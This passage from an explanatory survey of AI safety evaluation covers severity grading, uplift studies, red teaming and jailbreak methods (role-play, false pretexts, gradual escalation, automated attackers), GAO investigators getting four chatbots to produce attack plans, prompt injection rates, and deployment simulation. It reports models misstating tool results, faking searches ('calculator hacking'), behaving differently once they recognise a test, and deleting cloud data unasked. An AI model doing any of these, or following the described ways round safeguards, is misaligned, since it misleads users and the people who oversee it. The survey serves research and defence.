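C looks worse with the first set of weights, and D with the other two. The order changes once an answer in the top tier counts for more than 20/3 (about 6.7) times as much as one in the bottom tier.

Li and colleagues use the first set of weights. Their level 3 includes serious harm to individuals, so an answer about a catastrophe can count for at most 5/3 as much as an equally usable answer at that level. The levels are a reasonable way to sort questions, but few people would accept them as a measure of damage. A tester who publishes the number of failures at each level, rather than only an average severity score, lets readers apply other weights.

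### From refusals to safe completions

OpenAI changed how it trains models along these lines. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, explain that refusal training had taught models to judge the user's intention. This worked badly for dual-use requests, which have both legitimate and harmful purposes. In one example, OpenAI's o3 gave full technical details when the request was worded neutrally, but refused a slightly more suspicious request for the same details.

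The new training has two stages. In the first, the model learns from examples that consult OpenAI's written policy and then choose a full answer, a safe completion, or a refusal with a short reason and some alternatives. In the second, the model writes answers and receives a reward for each one,

*r* = *h* × *s*,

where *h* is how helpful the answer is and *s* is how well it follows the safety policy, both from 0 to 1. A detailed answer that seriously violates the policy might have *h* = 1 and *s* = 0, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might have *h* = 0.1 and *s* = 1, for a reward of 0.1. A safe completion with *h* = 0.6 and *s* = 1 earns 0.6, so the model learns to prefer it.

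The formula discourages mild violations without ruling them out. An answer with *h* = 0.9 and *s* = 0.7 earns 0.63, more than the safe completion. Whether a mild violation outscores the safe completion therefore depends heavily on how harshly the safety grader marks it.

Yuan and colleagues compared two pairs of models on about 9,000 requests from ChatGPT users, with four answers to each request. The first pair were experimental models that differed only in their safety training. The one trained on safe completions was safer on dual-use requests and about as safe on the rest, apart from a small decline on malicious requests for help with wrongdoing. The second pair was o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, and only GPT-5 Thinking was trained on safe completions. Its share of safe answers was 9 percentage points higher than o3's on dual-use requests and 10 points higher on malicious ones, but the models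 also differed in architecture, data and general ability.

In the experimental pair, helpfulness on malicious requests rose by more than one point on a four-point scale. Some of that increase comes from the scale, which gives a bare refusal the lowest mark and a refusal that offers alternatives a higher one.

A model graded each unsafe answer as negligible, low, moderate or high in harm, considering both how bad the harm could be and how likely it was. On 620 requests related to biological risks, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers were graded moderate or high, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. These percentages cover only the unsafe answers, so the difference is separate from any change in how many answers were unsafe. The experimental pair shifted in the same direction, which suggests that the new training explains at least part of the difference.

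People who hadn't seen OpenAI's policy broadly agreed. They compared answers to 2,000 requests and rated 90% of GPT-5 Thinking's answers safe, against 85% of o3's. The share they called clearly unsafe fell by half from o3 to GPT-5 Thinking, and by a third in the experimental pair.

Developers can also use severity to excuse a bad result. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that another version, gpt-5-main, did significantly worse than GPT-4o on sexually exploitative content. OpenAI's researchers then read the answers and judged the violations to be of low severity. They may well have been right, but a company that looks at severity only after a bad result will mostly find reasons to worry less. Grading every answer for severity, including the older model's, would avoid this problem.

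The Production Benchmarks in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra system card (September 2026) now use safe completion rate as their main measure. It gives credit for partial help that stays within policy, but it is still a yes-or-no check for violations, so a slight violation in an answer or action lowers the rate as much as a dangerous one. Other researchers prefer to keep refusals and improve them. *ALTSTEER* (2026), for example, adjusts a model while it is running so that its refusals include an explanation and safer alternatives.

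### Measuring uplift

An answer can be specific, convincing and about a terrible subject, yet give the reader nothing that a search engine wouldn't. Souly and colleagues chose requests that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour. A model that scores 1 on all of them cooperates with the requests, but its answers may add very little to what a criminal could already do.

Uplift measures that addition, and it requires a comparison group without the model. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend three conditions. Some people do a task with ordinary tools such as web search, others do it with the model as well, and the model also does it alone. The last condition shows whether the people contributed anything or simply passed on the model's work. The uplift ratio is

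*U* = *H*_AI / *H*,

where *H*_AI is the performance of people with the model and *H* that of people without it. If 40% succeed with the model and 10% without it, *U* is 4.

A ratio is easy to compare across tasks, but it hides the absolute change. *U* is 4 whether the model raises success from 0.1% to 0.4% or from 20% to 80%. If nobody succeeds without the model and someone succeeds with it, *U* is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a sign that the model has made a new kind of harm possible. In a small study, an infinite *U* could easily be due to chance. If each person has a 10% chance of succeeding without the model, a group of ten will have no successes about 35% of the time (0.9^10).

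Vaccaro and colleagues list nine earlier evaluations, one of which had ten people in each group. Four published no uplift ratio. Ratios in the other five range from 0.94, for teams planning a biological attack, to 2.5, for Claude Opus 4 on plans to acquire biological weapons. The same model's ratio was 1.82 on a different task, reconstructing a virus, so an uplift figure for a model means little unless the task is specified.

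For safety decisions, missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore want studies large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would cause concern, such as a ratio of 5. They also say that researchers who want to claim there is no dangerous uplift should test that claim directly. A study that finds no significant difference may simply have had too few participants to detect one.

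*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger effect than any on that list. Novices worked on biology problems at a computer, spending up to 13 hours on the hardest. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). This is strong evidence of uplift on these tasks, though the interval is too wide to tell whether the true ratio is above 5.

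Solving a problem on a screen is also easier than working with living material. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial that randomly assigned novices to work with or without language models on five tasks in a real laboratory. The trial took 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Developers release new models faster than researchers can plan, run and publish such a trial. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest predicting the uplift of new models from their benchmark scores and running new trials when the prediction is worrying. These predictions would need data from many more good trials than researchers have run so far.

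### How failures change as models improve

A more capable model may refuse more often and still be more dangerous when it fails. *HarmProfile* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026) looked for this pattern in 80,539 harmful outputs from 23 models. The models produced these outputs while doing work that looked legitimate, such as preparing test cases for a safety classifier. Each model's harmfulness score gave equal weight to StrongREJECT and to how often a grader picked its outputs as more harmful than those of other models.

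Ma and colleagues write that models' outputs become more harmful and more diverse as capability grows, but their evidence is much better for diversity. Diversity correlated with the models' ratings in a public ranking at 0.55 (p = 0.018), while harmfulness correlated at 0.35 (p = 0.149), which could easily be chance. The diversity result also needs some caution, because the instructions asked the models to vary their outputs and more capable models tend to follow instructions better.

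The differences between kinds of harm are easier to see. GLM-5.1 scored 0.91 for financial scams and 0.47 for dehumanising content. Grok 4.1 Fast scored 0.87 for helping with jailbreaks and 0.35 for copyright violations. A bank and a social network could reasonably rank these models differently, but they couldn't do so from a single attack success rate.

Ma and colleagues also tested whether their collection had reached the limit of what a model could produce. In one category, DeepSeek-V4-Flash produced few new topics after about 3,000 outputs. When the researchers gave it 100 topics it hadn't covered, it produced harmful text on all of them. The collection shows what the models produced under this method, and other methods might produce different results.

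### Experts and dangerous material

Critics object that severity grading needs experts, who are slow and expensive. In the SciHazard study, three doctoral candidates took an average of 1.47 hours to annotate each of 173 items. At that rate, annotating 31 models' answers to all 2,400 questions would take about 109,000 hours.

Experts also disagree, and how much they disagree depends on the question they are asked. When Li and colleagues asked for one overall harm score, agreement was 0.568 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement was higher, at 0.811, when the experts judged only whether someone could carry out the answer's instructions, and 0.768 when they judged how much the answer added to public knowledge. Much of the disagreement seems to have been about how to weigh the two.

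Testers can use a language model for most of the grading and have experts check it, but the check may reveal a bias. Jin and colleagues' grader scored harm 18.4 points higher than their experts did on a 100-point scale. The researchers use the grader only to rank models, not to measure absolute risk. Even a ranking can be wrong if it is based on expected harm. Suppose one model gives harmful answers 10% of the time with a true severity of 20, and another does so 6% of the time with a true severity of 40. Their expected harms are 2.0 and 2.4. If the grader adds 18.4 points to both severities, the expected harms become 3.8 and 3.5, and the first model wrongly appears more harmful.

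The other objection is that a tester can't grade a dangerous answer without first obtaining one. To find out whether a weapon design would work, the tester has to get the design from the model, store it and show it to someone qualified to judge. Souly and colleagues avoided this by using only requests with easily found answers. That makes their test safe to publish, but it leaves out the rare knowledge that could help an attacker most.

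Ma and colleagues publish their categories, scores and cleaned-up examples, and either withhold the most dangerous outputs or restrict them to verified researchers. This is sensible, but most readers can't check the grades. For uplift studies, Vaccaro and colleagues recommend harmless proxy tasks that need similar skills, such as making a benign protein with a structure like that of a dangerous one. They suggest that results on a proxy should explain at least 25% of the variation in results on similar tasks before anyone relies on the proxy. That would still leave up to three quarters of the variation unexplained, which is a lot of uncertainty for a decision about biological weapons.

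## The case for searching for the worst failure

Refusal rates and severity scores describe how a model handles the requests that testers chose, but someone who wants a harmful answer can write their own. If the model refuses, they can reword the request, invent a reason for it or start a new conversation. Testers with a background in computer security therefore want to know whether a person who keeps trying will eventually succeed. They can't learn this from an average over fixed requests.

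There is some evidence that such people exist. Authorities say that gunmen used AI to plan mass shootings in Florida and Canada, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). The Next Web reports that hundreds of users began asking ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons after OpenAI upgraded it, and that experts who read some of the conversations judged the information dangerously accurate. Many of these users may only have been curious, but OpenAI banned the accounts.

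### Ways around a refusal

Someone with a model's weights can retrain it until it stops refusing. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) separates this from attacks that use only prompts, which also threaten closed models because they don't require the weights.

Prompt attacks depend on disguise or persistence. An attacker may claim a legitimate purpose, ask the model to play a character, or begin with harmless questions and gradually change the subject. According to the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the gradual approach exploits a model's tendency to comply and avoids direct requests that could trigger safeguards. GAO also describes automated attacks, in which two or more AI systems reword a request, judge the result and repeat until a version works.

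### People as attackers

Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a model fail. In the best-documented early example, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic collected 38,961 attacks from 324 people in the United States. They recruited 307 of them on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and paid them $7.50 to $9.50 for every five conversations. They told participants to make an AI assistant behave badly and suggested a few topics, but did not define harm.

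After each message, the tester saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one. This doubled the chances of catching a bad reply and produced data for training a scoring model to predict which replies people would find less harmful. At the end of each conversation, testers rated their own success from 0 to 4. By their own account, they succeeded about 35% of the time.

Ganguli and colleagues compared four types of assistant, each in three sizes, from 2.7 billion to 52 billion parameters, or weights.

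| Type of assistant | How it worked | Effect of size on the worst reply |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | One example conversation placed before the user's message | No clear effect |
| Prompted | Fourteen examples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour | No clear effect |
| Rejection sampling | Wrote 16 replies and showed the two that the scoring model rated least harmful | No clear effect |
| Reinforcement learning | Trained to earn high marks from the scoring model | Less harmful as size increased |

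Models using rejection sampling were the hardest to attack, though partly because their replies tended to be evasive. The study's headline finding was the result for reinforcement learning, but it is based on scores from the same model whose high scores these assistants had been trained to earn. The testers' own ratings showed no clear trend with size. The larger models may well have been safer, but their training gave them an advantage on this measure.

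The comparison between plain and prompted assistants is better evidence for the security view. Prompting with the fourteen examples had made models, especially the largest ones, noticeably less toxic in earlier tests on fixed prompts, but it made no discernible difference against people who could adapt. Ganguli and colleagues suggest that the fixed prompts were less adversarial than a live conversation. A developer who relied on the earlier tests would have trusted this safeguard too much.

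People often disagreed about whether an attack had worked. Three reviewers rated each of 1,000 conversations. Fleiss's kappa, which extends Cohen's kappa to more than two graders, was 0.32 across their ratings and the original tester's. Reducing the ratings to success or failure raised kappa to 0.49. Some replies also needed an expert to judge them.

### Models as attackers

Paying people to write attacks is slow and expensive. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, gave the job to another model. Their method has three steps:

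1. A writer model produces a question.
2. The target model answers it.
3. A classifier estimates the probability *r* that the answer is offensive.

The target was a chatbot built on Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, and Gopher also generated the test questions. When the researchers asked it only for a list of questions to ask someone, it produced half a million. The chatbot gave offensive replies to 18,444 of them (3.7%), so the researchers found these failures without anyone writing an attack.

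They then trained the writer by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for each question according to the classifier's estimate:

reward = −ln(1 − *r*).

A question with *r* = 0.5 gets a reward of 0.69 and one with *r* = 0.99 gets 4.61, so the reward strongly favors questions that almost always work. After training, more than 40% of the writer's questions drew an offensive reply. But 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", because asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible worked well and training reinforced it.

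The reward causes this repetition. Suppose question A earns an average reward of 4 and question B earns 3.5. A writer that asks A with probability *q* and B otherwise earns 3.5 + 0.5*q* on average, which is highest when *q* = 1. The writer earns less on average by asking B than by asking A, even though a tester would like to know about both failures.

Perez and colleagues tried to prevent this with a penalty for moving too far from the writer's original habits. A weight α sets the strength of the penalty, and the reward gets the remaining weight, 1 − α. In theory, the best writer under this rule multiplies its original probability of asking each question by a factor proportional to

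(1 − *r*)^(−(1 − α)/α).

A question with *r* = 0.99 gets about 350 times the boost of one with *r* = 0.5 when α = 0.4, and about 9,200 times when α = 0.3. Real training only approximates this solution, but the calculation shows why a small change in α can matter so much. The "invisible" questions came from the run with α = 0.3. With α = 0.4, the questions were about as varied and as difficult for the chatbot as those that paid human testers had written for an earlier dataset.

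Human testers can have the same problem. Some of Anthropic's crowdworkers, who were paid by the set, used a template for insults and changed only a couple of words each time.

### Rewarding variety

Later methods reward the writer for finding something new as well as something harmful. In a simple version, the reward for a question is

*r* + λ(1 − *m*),

where *m* is its similarity to the closest earlier question, from 0 to 1, and λ sets the value of novelty. Suppose a near-copy has *r* = 0.9 and *m* = 0.95, while a new question has *r* = 0.6 and *m* = 0.2. The new question earns more whenever λ is above 0.4. If λ is too high, however, the writer can do well with novel questions that cause no harm at all.

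*Operationalizing a Threat Model* describes one such method, "curiosity-driven exploration" by Hong and colleagues, as a remedy for the heavy clustering of model-written attacks. *DiveR-CT* (2024) found that existing rewards that compare the meaning of a new attack with that of earlier ones encourage variety at first, but that the effect fades as training continues.

Another approach keeps an archive of only the best example of each kind of attack, so a near-copy can only replace the attack it resembles. *DiveR-CT* points out that the version it reviewed needed hand-picked attacks to start the archive, whereas reinforcement learning can start without any.

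*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) builds variety into the task instead. A model first generates many goals, each with its own criteria for success. The writer then receives one goal at a time and is rewarded by that goal's criteria. One harmless goal is to make an AI system persuade its user to exercise every day. A trick that works only for some other goal earns nothing, so the writer can't rely on one question, and the variety of its attacks depends on the variety of the goals.

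### Who does the red teaming now

The 2022 studies explain the basic methods, but developers no longer rely on anonymous crowdworkers and a single classifier. They use specialists for dangerous subjects. The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) describes how Kevin Esvelt, a scientist who has consulted for Anthropic and OpenAI, probes chatbots on virology, sometimes posing as a crime writer or an ethicist. He argues that companies can't fix a problem in this field until an expert warns them about it.

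Government researchers also attack models, often with more access than an ordinary attacker has. In 2025, OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute prototypes of its safeguards, models without guardrails, and access to its internal safety monitors, according to CyberScoop. Anthropic gave US and UK government researchers access to Claude at several stages of development, along with the classifier it uses to detect jailbreaks. Such access helps testers find weaknesses sooner and learn which layer of safeguards failed, but it makes the results harder to use as an estimate of what an outsider could do.

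Developers now use automated attackers to train models as well as test them. OpenAI's GPT-Red generates attacks against the company's models, and developers use these attacks to train later models to resist them. A model trained this way may learn to resist one attacker's methods but remain vulnerable to another's, so OpenAI also tests its models with held-out attackers, whose attacks it did not use in training.

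### Passing only if every attack fails

OpenAI reports how often a model resists all *n* attempts in an attacker's budget, a measure it calls worst-case defender success. If an attack on goal *i* has probability *pᵢ* of succeeding on each independent attempt, the expected pass rate over *k* goals is

*D*(*n*) = [(1 − *p*₁)^*n* + … + (1 − *pₖ*)^*n*] / *k*.

The number of attempts allowed per goal can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose model E fails on 2% of attempts for every goal, while model F fails on 30% of attempts for a tenth of the goals and never fails on the rest. With one attempt per goal, E ranks as safer because its average failure rate is 2% and F's is 3%. With 100 independent attempts per goal, F ranks as safer because it would be expected to fail at least once on about 10% of goals, compared with about 87% for E.

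| Attempts per goal | Model E passes | Model F passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.0% | 97.0% |
| 10 | 81.7% | 90.3% |
| 100 | 13.3% | 90.0% |

E looks slightly safer with one attempt but far worse with a hundred, because F fails on only a tenth of the goals. F could still be the worse model if that tenth includes the most dangerous goals, which is one reason to use severity grades alongside this measure.

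Real attackers also learn from each refusal, so their chance of success may rise. An attacker whose chance stays at 1% fails ten times in a row about 90% of the time. If the chance starts at 1% and rises by one percentage point with each attempt, the attacker fails all ten times only 57% of the time. A test that repeats the same attack ten times would miss this difference.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra includes fixed and adaptive tests, both run without the model's production safeguards. For the fixed tests, attacker models including GPT-Red wrote prompts about biology, violence and cybersecurity, and half the prompts in each subject came from a held-out attacker. Astra refused at high rates across these tests, more often than GPT-5.5 Thinking and GPT-5.6 Sol.

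The older models were at a disadvantage because the attackers had designed the prompts to break earlier GPT models. Even if a new model were no more robust overall, it would probably do better on prompts chosen for their success against its predecessors. OpenAI acknowledges that the older models should be expected to score lower. The high refusal rate suggests that the new model resists known attacks, but the gap between the models probably exaggerates the improvement.

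The adaptive test is fairer, because the attackers study each model's answers and change their strategy over several turns of conversation. OpenAI held all these attackers out of training and describes them as quite different from the ones it trained on. Astra did better than earlier models on this test too, which is the stronger evidence that its training taught it to resist more than a list of known attacks. OpenAI calls Astra its most robust frontier model to date. But the attackers came from OpenAI's own red teaming exercises, and an outsider may try attacks that none of them used.

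The same card reports an average for a different threat, indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as a web page. The share of these attacks that OpenAI's models resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, a model at the older rate would withstand 100 attempts only about 2% of the time, and one at the newer rate about 81% of the time. A gain of less than four points in the average can therefore matter a great deal against a persistent attacker, though someone who made 100 attempts would still have roughly a one in five chance of succeeding at least once.

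### The Government Accountability Office tests

In spring 2026, GAO investigators tested whether ordinary subscribers could plan an attack using ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, the four most widely used AI products in the United States. The results appear in GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, which became public on 18 November. Unlike OpenAI's tests, GAO's covered complete products with all their safeguards.

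One scenario involved an explosive device meant to cause mass casualties, and the other an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. GAO randomly assigned two products to each scenario and tested each product once. It labelled the products A to D in its results and did not reveal which product each letter stood for.

*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the investigators posed as people with limited knowledge of AI. They began with prewritten prompts drawn from academic studies, the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the research organisation MITRE. These prompts failed on all four products. The investigators then improvised, basing each new message on the previous answers. They planned to stop if they had no potentially feasible result after 24 working hours.

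None of the tests lasted that long. Each product supplied information for an attack in less than 12 hours, including specific targets, locations and methods, and in some cases timing. The safeguards responded every time, by refusing, removing information or suspending an account, but the investigators got past them with common techniques. One company suspended the covert account only after the testing had ended.

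GAO then checked whether the plans could work, through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, one of whom, ABC News reports, commanded a fire department's bomb squad. According to Brinsa, investigators also visited suggested locations and checked whether buying certain materials would trigger a report to the authorities. They built nothing, and safety and time constraints kept them from verifying every step. *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026) reports that the plans contained mistakes, with one putting roads in the wrong place and another overlooking high walls that would hide the target. GAO still judged the information viable, meaning that a person could probably carry out plans based on it.

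GAO was concerned that the products assembled existing information into a plan within hours, when the work would otherwise take weeks or months. That would be a large uplift, but GAO had no comparison group working without AI.

These tests illustrate the security view, because all four products would have scored perfectly on a fixed set made up of the prewritten prompts. Brinsa also reports that OpenAI reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses from the test and found that three fell short of its current policy. By that count, 99.1% of the responses were acceptable, yet the investigators still obtained a usable plan. Either the three bad answers were enough to produce the plan, or the investigators assembled it from answers that looked acceptable individually.

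The companies did not challenge the main finding in their replies. Anthropic accepted that a determined tester can get harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request, but said that it could not verify GAO's results. Google pointed out that GAO had tested earlier models. All four companies told GAO that they had improved their models and safeguards since the spring. This is plausible, but only new tests could show whether the same approach still works.

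### Skill, comparability and frequency

The result of a red teaming exercise depends heavily on who does it. In Anthropic's 2022 study, about 50 of the 324 testers produced some 80% of the attacks, and some testers were much more effective than others. If a developer hires weak testers, its model will look safer than it is. Defenders of the method reply that the error is only ever in that direction. An attack that produces genuinely dangerous instructions proves that the attack is possible, however skilled the tester was, while a failed attack proves much less. Testers can also report their expertise, access and hours spent. GAO's result is more worrying because its investigators used common techniques and took less than 12 hours per product.

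Differences in attackers' skill also make results hard to compare. If one team breaks model X in three hours and another breaks model Y in ten, Y may be more robust or its attackers may be less skilled. HarmBench addressed this in 2024 by running the same 18 attack methods, some of them image-based, against 33 models. Success rates were similar within model families and varied widely between them, which suggests that training mattered more than size. An automated attacker with a fixed budget offers the same consistency and can still adapt to each model. But outsiders can repeat the comparison only if they have the attacker, and publishing a strong one also makes it available to criminals.

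A standard set of attack methods also goes out of date, like any fixed test, because developers train their models to resist it. Using the same attacks on every model therefore makes the results easier to compare but the test less realistic. It seems reasonable to use the same automated attackers to rank models, and to let skilled people improvise when testing whether a product is safe to release.

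Red teaming gives the least information about how often failures occur. GAO succeeded in all four of its tests, which would happen about 2.6% of the time if the true chance of success were 40% per test. So if the four products were about equally vulnerable, similar investigators would probably succeed fairly often. But Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) rightly notes that GAO's summary doesn't report how often ordinary users could get the same results.

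Supporters of worst-case testing argue that if a weakness could enable an attack that kills hundreds of people, a developer should fix it without waiting to learn how many people have found it, because even one success is too many. The argument is weaker for milder harms, since an insult that takes a determined tester six hours to extract hardly matters.

Even for serious harms, a developer with limited time has to decide which weaknesses to fix first. The expected number of people who obtain a dangerous answer is the number who try multiplied by the chance that each succeeds. At a 40% chance of success, 100 attackers a year would mean about 40 successes a year, and one attacker every ten years would mean about one every 25 years. Red teaming helps estimate the chance of success, but the developer has to estimate the number of people who try from records of how people use the product.

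## The case for measuring failures in ordinary use

Developers can learn more from usage records than how many people attempt an attack. Supporters of a fourth view want tests to measure how often a model gives each kind of harmful answer once people are using it. They think testers should sample requests from real conversations, so that each kind of request is as common in the test as it is in use.

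Some harms also occur when no one is trying to get past a safeguard. A chatbot may reinforce a user's delusions or encourage a lonely person to depend on it. Measuring how often this happens requires data from ordinary conversations.

### Two tests made from real conversations

OpenAI runs two tests of this kind, and their results mean very different things. It introduced one of them, the Production Benchmarks, after models scored close to the maximum on its earlier tests. These benchmarks consist of cases that existing models handled badly, so error rates on them are far higher than in normal use.

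In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues give GPT-5.4's failure rates both on a benchmark of difficult prompts and in production, meaning real use by the public. On the benchmark, the model broke OpenAI's harassment policy 21% of the time and its hate policy 5.7% of the time. In production, the rates were 63.4 and 39.0 per 100,000 answers. Harassment was therefore 3.7 times as common as hate on the benchmark but only 1.6 times as common in production, so dividing every benchmark score by the same number would not recover the real rates.

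A set built from old failures may also miss the new ones a new model introduces. The second test, deployment simulation, avoids this by sampling conversations regardless of how the current model did in them. OpenAI published the method in June 2026. Testers pick a random message from recent conversations with the current model and delete everything after it. The new model then writes the next answer. A grader checks the answer for each listed type of failure, and an automated audit looks for unlisted types.

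If *K* of *N* new answers show a certain failure, the forecast for its rate is

(*K* + ½) / (*N* + 1).

The added half keeps the forecast above zero when *K* is zero, because a failure that wasn't observed can still happen. After release, OpenAI runs the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compares the observed rates with the forecast. A refusal rate on a fixed set can't be checked this way, because it isn't a forecast of behavior in use.

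### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 types of failure, including harmful content, such as help with violence, and misbehaviour by the model, such as misstating what a tool had returned.

Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were a real test of prediction, because the researchers simulated the earlier releases in retrospect. They publicly registered the GPT-5.4 forecasts before the model's release in March, then improved the simulation and registered new ones in April. People were already using the model by then, but nobody on the team had looked at the results. Registering the April forecasts before seeing the results protects against adjusting them to fit the outcome, though this is a slightly weaker safeguard than forecasting before release.

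The simplest prediction is whether a failure will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues focused on failures whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between one model and the next. Of the 13 such changes that both methods covered, the simulation got the direction right in 12 (92%) and the difficult prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the six misses for the difficult prompts concerned extremism, where every model had a failure rate of zero on those prompts, so they could not show any change. With smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts in 16.

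Predicting the rate itself is harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate were 10 failures per 100,000 answers, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 6.7. Some of the GPT-5.4 forecasts were accurate and others were not.

| Type of failure | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
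|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Misstating tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for tool results warned of a threefold rise. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The actual rate was 21 times the forecast. A developer who relied on this forecast would have expected the problem to almost disappear, but it tripled.

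Williams and colleagues also compared the simulation with a forecast that rates would not change. Their main registered hypothesis was that the simulation would be more accurate, and the data did not support it. The simulation was closer in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66). It was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, and less accurate in 6 of the other 9. This split somewhat favors the simulation, because a no-change forecast must be off by at least a factor of 1.5 in the first group, and nobody knows before release which categories will belong to it. The simulation is still worth having, because it roughly matches the no-change forecast on average and catches most of the large changes, which a no-change forecast can never predict.

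The simulation was closer than the rates estimated from the difficult prompts in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047). The researchers don't count this as confirmation, because they corrected a mistake in the comparison after seeing the results.

To find the source of the errors, they replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. A perfect simulation would reproduce the known rates, so any difference must come from the simulation or from chance. Most of the largest errors did come from the simulation, partly because it generated answers through different software from the live product. Without that problem, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging because software problems are easier to correct than errors caused by changes in what users ask.

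### Finding a failure that nobody had listed

Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1. It was the only significant new misbehaviour that OpenAI knows of in ChatGPT traffic from these releases, and Williams and colleagues found that their audit would have caught it before release. The older model's conversations contained no examples of it, but the new model showed the behaviour when it answered the ordinary requests from those conversations.

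This is a single retrospective success, and the failure was fairly common. The audit of real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new type of failure, and the researchers estimate that it would have caught any type that occurred more than about three times per 100,000 answers. That estimate assumes that the audit detects every type with at least ten examples in the sample. The audit was also limited to new kinds of misbehaviour by the model, such as deception, and did not cover new kinds of harmful content.

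### The GPT-5.6 forecasts

OpenAI began to report the method more formally in the system card for GPT-5.6, published in July 2026. The company replayed GPT-5.5 conversations using GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the new family, and forecast 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 turns (a turn is one answer from the model). That rate sounds negligible, but it would mean 8,600 violations a day for a hypothetical service with 100 million daily turns.

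On average, OpenAI expected about as much disallowed content from the model as from GPT-5.5. The two notable changes were a 40% rise in sexual content, from 0.05% to 0.07% of turns, and a fall of roughly 40% in bad responses about mental health, from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI judged that the rise did not materially alter the model's risk. It counted a change as significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 10% of the time, and did not correct for testing several categories. If there were ten categories and none had really changed, that rule could be expected to produce up to one false alarm.

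OpenAI put the median error of this simulation at a factor of 1.2, lower than the 1.5 in the research, but the two figures measure different things. The 1.2 comes from replaying GPT-5.5's conversations with GPT-5.5 itself, which leaves out any error caused by people using the new model differently, so it does not estimate the likely error of the GPT-5.6 forecasts. The company could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation too much since making them. It promised to make such checks a priority, which is important because an unchecked forecast has little advantage over an ordinary test score.

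### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness means that a model recognises a test, which may change how it behaves. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 1% of the risky requests it classifies as real and 0.1% of those it classifies as tests. If it classifies 95% of test requests as tests, its measured failure rate will be 0.05 × 1% + 0.95 × 0.1%, or about 0.15%. If it classifies 5% of real requests as tests, its failure rate in ordinary use will be about 0.96%, more than six times as high.

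Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations into tests and real use. It labelled as tests 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of simulated ones, and between 98.9% and 100% of the conversations in six groups of conventional tests. It seemed to recognise the conventional tests from obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. The real conversations it mislabelled often came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

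A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it unprompted, so the researchers also searched the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, for remarks about graders or monitoring. These appeared in 0.12% of real conversations and 0.08% of simulated ones. In tests designed to tempt a model into scheming or cheating, the rates were 62% and 76%. The conventional tests in this comparison covered scheming, cheating, coding and mathematics. None was a set of plainly harmful requests like HarmBench, so the study didn't measure how often models recognise such requests as tests.

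Models can behave better or worse in tests than in ordinary use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests for agents and in similar situations from real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed its results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. A model that misunderstands a test can therefore look more dangerous than it is.

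Simulation may also be losing some of its advantage as models improve. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI simulated its use as a coding agent on 54,218 tasks that employees had given to earlier models. Another model imitated the tools, because an unreleased agent could do real damage on live systems. Astra took 34 actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking, while GPT-5.6 Sol took 73, a difference too large to be due to chance.

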